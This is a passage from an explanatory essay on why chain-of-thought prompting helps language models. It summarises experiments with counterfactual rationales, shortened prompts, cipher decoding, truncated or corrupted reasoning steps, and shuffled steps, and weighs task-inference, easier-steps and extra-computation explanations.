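Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh did test rationales, using counterfactual prompts on two sizes of PaLM (62 and 540 billion parameters), an instruction-tuned GPT-3, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Most of their analysis concerns the smaller PaLM. The four tasks were solving GSM8K problems, answering questions about dates, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and sorting single-digit numbers.

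They divided each rationale into symbols, patterns and text. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or the names of players. Patterns are the structures that combine symbols, such as equations. Text is everything else. In one GSM8K exemplar, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The rationale starts with his 5 toys, then gives the 4 more from his parents, and ends with the equation 5 + 4 = 9. The numbers are the symbols, the equation is the pattern, and the remaining words are the text.

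The division is less clear in other tasks. For the sentence "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line", the rationale is that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The pattern here is the sentence structure, in which one clause gives the player's sport and the next gives the sport the activity belongs to. A sorting rationale is a chain like 1 < 2 < 3, with no text.

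### The arithmetic results

On GSM8K, the smaller PaLM scored 10.11% with standard prompting and 27.37% with intact rationales, a gain of 17.26 points. These are its results with altered rationales:

| Change to the rationales | How Shawn's rationale changes | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals for whole numbers | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 28.20 | 105% |
| Greek letters for numbers | α + λ = π | 25.70 | 90% |
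| Wrong equations | 5 + 4 = 7 | 24.39 | 83% |
| Inverted word order | "With 5 toys, Shawn started" | 23.22 | 76% |
| Equations removed | Stops at "4 more toys" | 21.46 | 66% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | "with Shawn toys 5 started" | 17.01 | 40% |
| Mismatched entities | Teddy has cookies | 16.60 | 38% |
| Words shuffled across the rationale | Scrambled words, then 5 + 4 = 9 | 10.84 | 4% |
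| Equations only | 5 + (2 * 2) = 9 | 10.01 | −1% |
| Rationales from other questions | A sum about bus passengers | 2.98 | −41% |

The best-known result comes from replacing the numbers in the rationales with Greek letters. A rationale that ends in α + λ = π can't teach a model arithmetic, yet it kept 90% of the gain. The model also tended to solve the same problems as it did with the intact prompt. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 between the Greek-letter prompt and the intact one, compared with 0.10 between standard prompting and the intact prompt. Deleting every number lowered accuracy to about 12%, so the rationales did need some symbols.

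Removing equations looks less harmful when measured by the share of the gain kept. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh write that prompts without patterns perform about as badly as standard prompting. On GSM8K, however, rationales without equations kept about two thirds of the gain. (Their prose describes this condition as keeping only the equations, but the sample rationale and the model's outputs show that it kept only the text.) Equations without text did not work at all on GSM8K.

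The other models did not always follow the same pattern. Their shares of the gain on GSM8K were:

| Change to the rationales | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | GPT-3 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong equations | 83% | 105% | 118% | 100% |
| Mismatched entities | 38% | 81% | 109% | 85% |
| Equations removed | 66% | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| Words shuffled across the rationale | 4% | 54% | not tested | 20% |

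With intact rationales, GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across runs with different exemplar orders, so its figures above 100% are probably noise. Wrong equations did little harm to any model, but removing the equations eliminated most of Codex's gain, perhaps because it had trained on so much code. Only the smallest model did much worse when the rationale mentioned cookies and the question was about toys, although Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh call matching entities "crucial". Some of that model's answers included objects from the exemplars. When asked how much longer Harry slept than James, it began with nine cars in a parking lot, then moved on to James's six hours of sleep and got the right answer.

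### Why bare equations failed

Wei and colleagues had also found that bare equations helped little on GSM8K. They concluded that the questions are too hard to translate into equations without first reasoning in words.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's examples fit that explanation. In one problem, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the question is how much it will grow in 13 years. With full rationales, the model calculated a growth rate of 2 inches a year and multiplied it by 13 to get 26. With equations only, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104. Another question is how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. With full rationales, the model wrote down how many legs each kind of animal has, then calculated the total, 48. With equations only, it added up the animals and answered 17.

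This result fits poorly with the task-comprehension view. An exemplar that gives Shawn's question, the equation 5 + (2 × 2) = 9 and the answer makes it clear that the task is to solve a word problem, and it shows the calculation too. If exemplars helped mainly by showing what the task was, bare equations should have kept a good part of the gain. The model seems to have needed room to write down the facts before calculating, as the easier-steps view holds.

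The task is also clear from a GSM8K question itself, which ends with something like "How many toys does he have now?", and the exemplars in standard prompting already pair such questions with numbers. It is hard to see what a rationale could add about what the question asks. Kojima and colleagues' bare instruction to think step by step contains no information about the task, yet it produced most of the gain that rationales did in the same version of GPT-3.

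### Sport, sorting and dates

The evidence for this view is stronger when the question itself says less about what the task is. In the sports task, PaLM 62B scored 71.08% with standard prompting and 93.67% with intact rationales. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh then made the rationales false but kept their structure. The false rationales called Jamal Murray a soccer player, for example, and said that being perfect from the line was part of soccer. PaLM 62B's accuracy fell to 46.02%, slightly below chance and 25 points below standard prompting. Codex and the larger PaLM also fell to around 54%.

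PaLM 62B still wrote well-formed rationales, but they contained false facts. For instance, it described a hockey player as a basketball player and a basketball move as part of American football. One plausible reading is that the model correctly inferred the task the exemplars demonstrated, which was to assign people and activities to the wrong sports. An arithmetic exemplar that ends in 5 + 4 = 7 looks like a slip in a familiar task, but the reasoning in the sports task consists entirely of facts, so false ones change the task itself.

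Another set of changes replaced parts of the rationale with placeholders, which showed which parts mattered most. Accuracy was 92.11% when ACTIVITY replaced the activity and about 86% when PERSON replaced the player's name, but it fell to 64.59%, below standard prompting, when SPORT replaced the sport. The model can copy the player and the activity from the question, but it has to recall the sport from training, and the rationale apparently helps mainly by prompting that recall. With SPORT in the exemplars, the model wrote that Norman Powell is a "SPORT1 player" and that a blocking foul belongs to "SPORT2", then answered no. This is the best evidence for the claim that exemplars show a model what to write.

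Changing the exemplars raised accuracy on sorting, the opposite of the result on sport. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh deliberately left out any instruction to sort. With intact single-digit exemplars, PaLM 62B scored 60.6%, and it often just counted from 1 to 9. When the exemplars used numbers of 10 and above, it scored 80.0% on the same single-digit questions. A chain like 11 < 23 < 34 is hard to mistake for counting, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that these exemplars made it clearer that the task was sorting.

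The explanation is reasonable, but the figure is unreliable. Accuracy with larger numbers varied from 66.4% to 91.2% over three runs, and the difference from intact exemplars was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The sorting results also conflict in places. For exemplars that list the digits in descending order, one table gives 45.0% and another 79.3%.

A smaller sorting experiment is more convincing. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used about 50 questions whose sorted answer began with 1 and about 50 whose answer began with 2, and kept the number of exemplars constant:

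| First number in the exemplars' rationales | Answers beginning with 1 (% correct) | Answers beginning with 2 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Always 2 | 0.0 | 68.9 |
| Some of each | 91.1 | 84.4 |

Exemplars that all begin with 1 are consistent with sorting, but also with the narrower task of writing a list that starts with 1. The model seems to have inferred the narrower task, and a single kind of counterexample was enough to rule it out. This closely matches what Xie and colleagues' theory would predict. PaLM 62B could already sort, and better exemplars made clear that sorting was the task.

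Results on the date task fell between these cases and arithmetic. The model scored 44.84% when the rationales contained wrong dates, almost the same as the 45.18% it scored with intact ones. Inverting the word order reduced the score to 30.75%, slightly below standard prompting, and also eliminated the gain on the sports task. Changing the word order of the questions alone made little difference in any of the three tasks that have text. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that word order matters more when the answer comes from the sentences than when it comes from an equation.

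### Shorter rationales

If rationales mainly tell the model what to write, much of their wording should be unnecessary. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested this with shortened prompts. They cut the sports rationale to "Jamal Murray -> basketball. perfect from the line -> basketball." PaLM 62B scored 94.6% on the sports task with the short prompts, against 93.7% with full sentences. On dates, its score rose from 44.7% to 51.3%. Across four models and four tasks, the short prompts did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, all except Codex on GSM8K.

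The researchers report that prompts shrank by a factor of 1.39 on average and outputs by 1.58, but the sorting task accounts for most of that. For dates and sport, the prompts shrank by a factor of about 1.17. The GSM8K comparison doesn't properly test shortening, because they found no systematic way to shorten those rationales and instead chose different problems with shorter solutions. The model's answers on GSM8K got slightly longer.

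The arrows in the sports prompts are at least as unnatural as inverted English, so familiar style can't fully explain why inversion hurt performance. The arrow version puts the player before the sport, while in inverted English ("A basketball player Jamal Murray is") the model has to predict the sport before it has written the name, which may be harder.

### Can "what" and "how" come apart?

The case against learning "how" rests mainly on two changes that did little damage, the Greek letters and the wrong equations, but both left the method in the rationale. With Greek letters, Shawn's rationale still shows that the answer comes from adding the gifts to the starting number, and arguably shows it more generally than the version with numbers. The equation 5 + 4 = 7 still has the right quantities and the right operation. Giving each question a rationale from some other question did remove the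 method, and accuracy fell to 2.98%. A model that learns how to solve problems from its exemplars would probably produce much the same results.

A better argument for Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's view is that the exemplars show too few methods to explain the range of problems the model can solve. Their eight GSM8K exemplars only add, subtract and multiply small whole numbers. With those exemplars, PaLM 62B solved a problem in which half of 100 hats are red and three fifths of the rest are blue. It must have learned to work with fractions in training. The model's existing abilities also tightly limit how much exemplars can help. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made the numbers much larger in 25 questions the model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to 12%. Correcting the arithmetic with a calculator raised it only to 30%.

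Exemplars, then, probably teach little method for familiar school arithmetic, but this isn't true of every task. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, GPT-4 solved far more problems when the rationales contained a general algorithm than when the exemplars had no rationales. Both prompts made the task equally clear, so the improvement is hard to explain unless the model learned something about how to solve the problems.

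The inference theory doesn't help separate what the task is from how to do it, because a concept can be almost anything that makes text coherent. Both "word problem" and "word problem solved one step at a time" could be concepts. A model that recognises the second has recognised a procedure, and whether to call that "what" or "how" is largely a matter of taste. The distinction is useful only when an experiment can specify the task without giving the method, as in Blocksworld.

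### How it differs from the format view

The format view and the task view both hold that the model already has the abilities it needs, and both predict that wrong sums in the exemplars will do little harm. Their predictions differ when a change to the exemplars affects the task but not the form. The false sports rationales had the same form as the true ones and still brought accuracy down to chance. Rationales from other questions had ordinary sentences, equations and a final answer, but they did worse than no rationales. Exemplars that all began with 1 looked just like the mixed ones. In each case the format view predicts a much smaller loss than the one observed.

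A defender of the format view could say that form includes the relation between a question and its rationale, so a sum about buses under a question about toys would be an error of form. "Form" would then include what the task is, and the two views would differ little. They are also hard to tell apart when an exemplar shows which facts to write and in which order, as the sports exemplars do, because this is both information about the task and a template.

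### What demonstrations change inside a model

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this question by examining models' internals in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They gave models a puzzle about a hidden map, which in the basic version is a four-by-four grid with the name of a fruit at each position. The prompt lists the fruits met on a random walk between neighbouring positions, then gives a few pairs in which the second fruit lies two places to the right of the first. The model has to complete a new pair.

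Models did poorly when the prompt contained only this puzzle. They did better when it also contained solved puzzles with the fruits in different places, so that there was no answer to copy. This held for nine models from seven families, and the solved puzzles helped even when their grids had a different shape.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple readout, to recover which fruits are neighbours from the model's internal activity. The probe did about equally well with no solved puzzles in the prompt and with 32, so the model had built the map either way. Next they erased the map from the internal activity. When the prompt contained solved puzzles, this damaged the model's predictions more than erasing an unrelated part of the same size did. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead a model to use a map that it builds anyway but otherwise leaves mostly unused.

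This supports the idea that examples help the model use something it already has. It doesn't show whether they do so by indicating what the task is or by showing how to use the map, since the solved puzzles could do both. The puzzles also had no written reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues say that other effects, such as ruling out candidate answers, contributed to the improvement.

A model also has to keep the content of the exemplars apart from the question it is answering. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes failures that occurred when researchers switched off selected attention heads, the components that let each token draw on earlier ones. One was "exemplar-target contamination", which sounds much like the parked cars in the problem about sleep. The evidence consists of chosen examples, so it is unclear how common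 the failure was. But it is consistent with the view that the model infers the task from the exemplars and has to ignore their details.

### Where exemplars should help, on this view

If exemplars mainly convey the task, they should help most when the question leaves the task unclear, and a plain description of the task should work about as well as the exemplars. The benefit should level off after the first few exemplars, once they have ruled out other possible tasks, and varied exemplars should work better than uniform ones. Mistakes in the rationales should do little harm unless they suggest a different task. Exemplars should not help with tasks the model lacks the ability to do.

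The view also predicts that rationales add little when the questions and answers alone make the task clear. GSM8K seems to be a counterexample, since its questions are explicit and rationales still nearly tripled PaLM 62B's accuracy. Sorting would be a fairer test. If the view is right about sorting, adding "sort these numbers" to the prompt should remove most of the difference between single-digit and larger-number exemplars.

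## The view that written steps make each prediction easier

On the easier-steps view, written steps help because a model can often predict each step reliably when it can't predict the answer directly. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on both pages might still do badly if it had to answer at once. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it then only has to describe the climate of Paris, which its training data covers well.

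The main prediction of this view is that the answer should depend on the content of the steps, especially when the model would struggle to answer without them.

### Training data that covers only neighbouring facts

It is a little odd that reasoning helps at all, since a model gets no new information about the world by writing. Prystawski and colleagues' explanation is that training text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things. A model can learn how A relates to B from some documents and how B relates to C from others, without ever seeing A and C together. If A is related to C only through B, the model can combine the two:

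P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

The sum is over the possible values of B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and that A matches B 90% of the time, as B does C. If A is 1, C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A with C might do no better than guess 0.5. If it has learned the two neighbouring relations slightly wrong, as 86% instead of 90%, it can still go through B and estimate 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76, which reduces its error from 0.32 to 0.06.

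Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data contains only adjacent pairs. Their idealised model minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its predictions towards a uniform guess. For adjacent variables, it ends up with a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess. For distant variables it has no data, so it simply guesses. Going through the intermediate variables gives

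λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × (uniform guess)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The error is therefore 1 − λ times the error of the direct guess. The proof requires the conditional probabilities to be doubly stochastic, which means that they sum to 1 over either variable.

The theorem is not very surprising, because it compares a model that has some relevant information with one that has none. The benefit also shrinks as the chain gets longer. In the example above, λ is 0.9 for one link and 0.81 for two. After 20 links it would be about 0.12, so the stepwise estimate would be only slightly better than a guess.

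The experiment is more informative because it tested whether a real transformer, the architecture behind large language models, behaves this way. The researchers generated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with 100 random links between them, and kept the ten networks best suited to the test. Each training sample listed the values of one randomly chosen variable and some of those near it, in the form "X42=1". For each network, the researchers picked 25 pairs of strongly related but non-adjacent variables and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair. They then asked a model with about 33 million parameters, trained from scratch, for the probability of one member's value given the other's.

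They compared four ways of getting the answer:

- Direct prediction, with no steps.
- Scaffolded generation, in which the model first filled in the values of the most useful intermediate variables, chosen by the researchers.
- Free generation, in which the model chose the intermediate variables itself.
- Negative scaffolded generation, in which the model filled in the same number of irrelevant variables.

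Scaffolded and free generation were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, although it added just as many tokens. In 70% of cases, the variables the model chose for itself accounted for all the influence that one member of the pair had on the other.

The benefit of written steps depended on the training data. When samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model didn't learn reliable relations that it could chain together. When samples contained almost all the variables, steps made little difference. Steps were also unnecessary for strongly related pairs that appeared together in training, since direct prediction was already almost perfect. But a model that learned every relation directly, by seeing all the variables together, needed about 650 million tokens of training to match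 what free generation achieved after about 200 million tokens of local data.

The result is harder to apply to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting because Prystawski and colleagues averaged each estimate over ten sampled sets of steps, while a user usually gets one chain. With only one or two sets, stepwise answers were less accurate than direct ones, because the sampled values added noise. This noise may matter less in arithmetic, where 23 − 20 has only one right value, than in a network of uncertain relations. The researchers also note that their results apply best to zero-shot chain of thought, since their prompts contained no examples of reasoning.

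### Learning the steps from the exemplars

In that experiment, the model had learned the individual steps in training. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that had to learn the steps from the exemplars. The exemplars contained numbers instead of language. Each one showed an input to a small, randomly generated neural network and the network's output, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The small network computed

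y = v · max(0, Wx)

where x is a list of d input numbers, W is a table of k × d weights, and v is a list of k weights. The "rationale" was the list of k intermediate values, max(0, Wx).

With d = 10 inputs and k = 8 intermediate values, there are 80 weights in W and 8 in v. An exemplar without a rationale gives the model one number that depends on all 88 weights, so the number of exemplars needed grows at least in proportion to k × d. A rationale also gives the model the intermediate values, each of which depends on only 10 weights. Once those values are known, the output depends on only the 8 weights in v. The number of exemplars needed then grows with the larger of k and d.

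Li and colleagues also separated the effect of seeing steps from the effect of writing them. A six-layer transformer solved the task with about 60 exemplars if it saw the intermediate values in the exemplars and wrote its own before answering. It failed if it saw them but had to answer immediately, though a model twice as deep and twice as wide succeeded. Without any intermediate values, even the larger model still made errors after 100 exemplars. That is more exemplars than there are unknown weights, so a shortage of information may not be the only reason for the errors, and working out the whole function in one go also seems to have been too hard.

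In Li and colleagues' account, the model uses the rationales in two stages, filtering and learning. To predict an intermediate value, it first filters the exemplars, keeping the inputs and intermediate values and ignoring the outputs. It then learns how the inputs relate to the intermediate values, and repeats the process for the next step. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this if part of it can carry out linear regression. They also found evidence of filtering in a six-step task. The model's error on a given step didn't change when they replaced everything in the exemplars with random numbers except the two entries relevant to that step.

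In the six-step task, each step applied one of the same four transformations. A model that wrote every step had to learn only those four, whereas one that answered directly faced 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations. The model that wrote every step could solve a new problem after one exemplar, but the one that answered directly never learned the combinations and did only as well as ordinary linear regression. Models that wrote two or three longer steps eventually became as accurate as the one that wrote six, but took longer to train.

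These models trained only on such tasks, so they show what a transformer can learn to do with exemplars, rather than what a language model does with them. Wrong equations in the exemplars did little harm in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's experiments on GSM8K, although a language model should learn wrong arithmetic from them if it learned its arithmetic steps the way these models did. Li and colleagues' theory seems a better fit for tasks such as Blocksworld, where GPT-4 did much better with exemplars that contained an algorithm.

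### Decoding a cipher one letter at a time

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested the view on a task that large language models already partly knew. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter strings after seeing one exemplar. With standard prompting, it got none right for most shifts. When the exemplar showed its message being decoded one letter at a time, GPT-4's average accuracy was 32%.

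That improvement is what the easier-steps view predicts, since one letter is easier to decode than a whole word. But the probability of the whole word still mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the strings when the answers were likely words, such as "mariner", and 26% when they were unlikely ones, such as "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answers for 100 strings of each kind:

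| Shift | Type of answer | All steps correct | Final answer correct | Final answer correct despite a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13 | Likely | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16 | 26 | 19 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all the steps right equally often for both types of answer. The 44-point difference in accuracy therefore arose when it put the letters together. For example, if its steps gave S, T, A and Z, it might write "STAY". This corrects a mistake in the steps if the answer is "STAY", but creates a mistake if the answer is "STAZ".

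So the answer depended both on the steps and on how likely it was on its own. This is compatible with the easier-steps view if the steps only need to make the answer easier to predict. A few correct letters may be enough to make a familiar word the most likely continuation. But this result counts against the idea that the model just carries out the steps and reports the result.

The view also holds that steps are easier when the training data covers them well, but the evidence for this is less clear. A shift of 13 should be the hardest because it moves each letter as far as possible around the alphabet. It is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers, and GPT-4 was unusually accurate on it. But the table shows that GPT-4's steps were correct less often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4. Familiarity seems to have helped mainly with the final answer,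 perhaps because GPT-4 could partly decode the string without using its steps.

The researchers then tested whether the content of the steps mattered. They told GPT-4 to go through the letters as before but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they also asked it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. In both versions, accuracy fell to about the level of standard prompting. The steps therefore helped only when GPT-4 wrote out the decoded letters.

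### Putting the reasoning after the answer

Another way to test whether the answer depends on the steps is to have the model write them after the answer. Wei and colleagues did this by moving the rationale in each exemplar to the end. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B then did about as well as with standard prompting.

The altered exemplars still contained the same facts and calculations, so they should have kept much of the gain if rationales helped mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge or by making the task clear. However, the result doesn't favour the easier-steps view over the extra-computation view, because a model that answers first has neither useful steps nor extra tokens to draw on.

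Their test with bare equations does support the easier-steps view in particular. Unlike on GSM8K, these exemplars did improve accuracy on problems with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to predict from the question. On harder problems, the equation itself is the difficult prediction. In one, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20 minutes. LaMDA had to write an equation for his total and produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. (The equation happens to equal 9, the correct answer, but LaMDA got the sum wrong too.)

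### Cutting the steps short or adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the generated steps directly. They asked a 175-billion-parameter model, trained by Anthropic as an assistant, to think step by step about multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. In one test, they cut the steps off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

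They measured how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the steps. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and 1 means that it always did. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
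| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The steps mattered most on AQuA, where the model did worst without them. Removing them changed its answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, where it got nearly everything right even without them. This roughly fits the easier-steps view. The wording of the steps mattered little, since accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased them. Replacing the steps with dots gave no benefit.

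But a model can depend on its steps without benefiting from them. On LogiQA the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it. The view explains these results only if the individual steps were also hard to predict, which Lanham and colleagues didn't measure.

The researchers also found that a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight benchmarks. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, models changed their answers less often on easier sums. Both results suggest that a model relies less on its steps when it can already predict the answer.

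Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty in more detail. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put a mistake in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three types. The model could bypass the mistake by carrying on as if it weren't there, correct it explicitly, or propagate it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave these results, in per cent:

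| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Bypassed | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The last column is the most reliable. A language model did much of the sorting, and changing its instructions moved the share of bypasses among the recovered answers from 4% to 89%. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is probably also too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that 24% of those continuations propagated the mistake, compared with 44% in the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

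The researchers mostly put wrong numbers into GSM8K and wrong claims into the other two benchmarks, so the type of mistake could have explained the difference. To check, Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The model propagated 64.5% of these, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Wrong claims on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and propagated more mistakes on each: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small reasoning-trained model from DeepSeek propagated only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, though it was often less accurate than Gemma. It may have been trained to check its work, which would make mistakes in the steps less harmful however hard the problem is.

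Jia and Mu describe the steps on easy tasks as decorative, but their test can't quite show that. The model still had the question and could write more steps before answering, so it might have redone a wrong sum and relied on the new steps. When Bao and colleagues changed the digits throughout GPT-3.5's steps on GSM8K and then asked for an answer, it got almost nothing right. The models were different, but both results make sense if a model can correct one mistake by writing more steps, and otherwise depends on the steps already there.

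A model that finds a problem hard is also less likely to notice a mistake or know how to fix it. The rise in propagated mistakes could therefore be partly due to the model failing to correct them, rather than relying more on the steps.

### Reading an answer from shuffled steps

If each step depends on the ones before it, shuffling the steps might be expected to ruin the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found that it usually doesn't. They had three large models reason in the normal way about 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and collected ten sets of steps for each problem. They then altered the steps, gave them back to the same model, and added the words "Thus, the answer is" so that it had to answer immediately. The results, in per cent correct, were:

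| Steps given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words with similar frequencies | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The last two rows support the main prediction of the easier-steps view. Steps with the right content helped a great deal, while random words in their place barely helped.

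Chen and colleagues then masked parts of GPT-OSS's steps to see which content mattered. Masking every letter of the alphabet raised its accuracy slightly, to 96.0%. Masking every digit reduced it to zero, which is unsurprising because the answers were numbers. Masking only the correct answer, wherever it appeared, reduced accuracy to 73.3%. The model could often still work out the answer from the remaining numbers, perhaps in one easy step.

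Order mattered more when the steps contained less information. When both the letters and the answer were masked, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 51.8%. The effect of order also depended on the task. On a programming benchmark, shuffling all the words reduced OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.25%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models might not need to write their steps in order, and could perhaps write several at once to save time. They acknowledge that they tested only whether a model can extract an answer from finished steps, which is much easier than writing them. In one of their examples, the answer is 70, and that number appears seven times in the model's steps as the answer or the final sum, so someone who didn't know how to solve the problem could still find it in the shuffled text.

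In the cafeteria problem, the model writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, then gives the answer as 9. A reader could still find the answer if those lines were in reverse order. But to write 3 + 6 = 9 first, the model would have to work out that 3 apples were left after lunch without writing down the subtraction. To write the answer first, it would have to do both calculations without writing them down.

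The model had already written the steps in order, so shuffling them afterward tests only the link from the steps to the answer. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing out-of-order writing when they put the answer before the reasoning, and the benefit disappeared. A fuller test would make models write all their steps in a random order from the start.

### Showing where to cut the problem

If a model can already do each step, exemplars can still help by showing it where to divide the problem, so that no single prediction is too hard. This would explain why, in Wei and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the coin-flip task depended so much on who wrote the rationales, and why only one of three researchers could write a prompt that worked for reversing lists. The writers all showed step-by-step reasoning for the same tasks, but they may have divided it differently.

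The cipher experiments offer a more direct comparison. Prabhakar and colleagues wrote another exemplar that split the decoding of each letter into smaller steps: turn the letter into a number, subtract the shift, and turn the result back into a letter. GPT-4 did better with this than with the exemplar that decoded each letter in one step. When the researchers rewrote the whole task with numbers instead of letters, its accuracy was almost perfect, so GPT-4 could already do the arithmetic but the one-step exemplar didn't lead it to use that ability. The longer exemplar also listed the number for each letter, so the smaller steps may not account for all of the improvement.

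Errors in the exemplar made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy, as one would expect if the exemplar mainly showed how to divide the task into steps. Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters in the exemplar's steps with random ones, and in another test described a shift of 13 while demonstrating a shift of 14.

Showing steps that make each prediction easier is a more specific role than showing the form of an answer. The Blocksworld exemplars that only justified each action had many steps but helped little, perhaps because choosing the action was still a single hard prediction.

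Models may not always need to be shown how to divide a problem into steps. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, the model's own choice of intermediate variables worked as well as the ideal choice. The success of the prompt "Let's think step by step" suggests that large models can often choose their own steps too. Wang and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, lost little accuracy overall when its exemplars contained invalid reasoning. They concluded that the model learned little from the exemplars about how to reason.

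Exemplars also don't guarantee that a model will break a new problem into the right steps. One of Wei and colleagues' examples asks how many pieces Tracy gets when she cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 540B first converted 4 feet to 48 inches, then divided by 6 to get 8. PaLM 62B skipped the conversion and wrote 4 × 6 = 24. The researchers examined 45 of PaLM 62B's errors and attributed 18 to a missing step and 20, including this one, to misunderstanding the problem. If the easier-steps view is right, an exemplar that converts units should help the smaller model with Tracy's wire, even if the exemplar's conversion is wrong, while another exemplar about tennis balls should help very little.

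## The view that longer outputs give the model more computation

On the extra-computation view, a model answers better after a long output because it has done more processing by then. Most of the support is mathematical. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute when it has to answer immediately, and shown that it can overcome some of these limits by writing tokens first.

### Why one forward pass is limited

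Within each layer, a transformer processes all its tokens at the same time, using what the previous layer computed for each token and the ones before it. One layer can therefore do a lot of work, as long as no part of that work depends on the result of another. Work that has to happen in order needs several layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so GPT-3 uses 96 whether the question is a short sum or a long proof.

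Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* attributes this design to the way models are trained. The whole training text already exists, so a network that processes every word at once lets developers split the work across many processors. A trained model writes one token at a time, so it benefits much less from the parallel design but still has the design's limitations.

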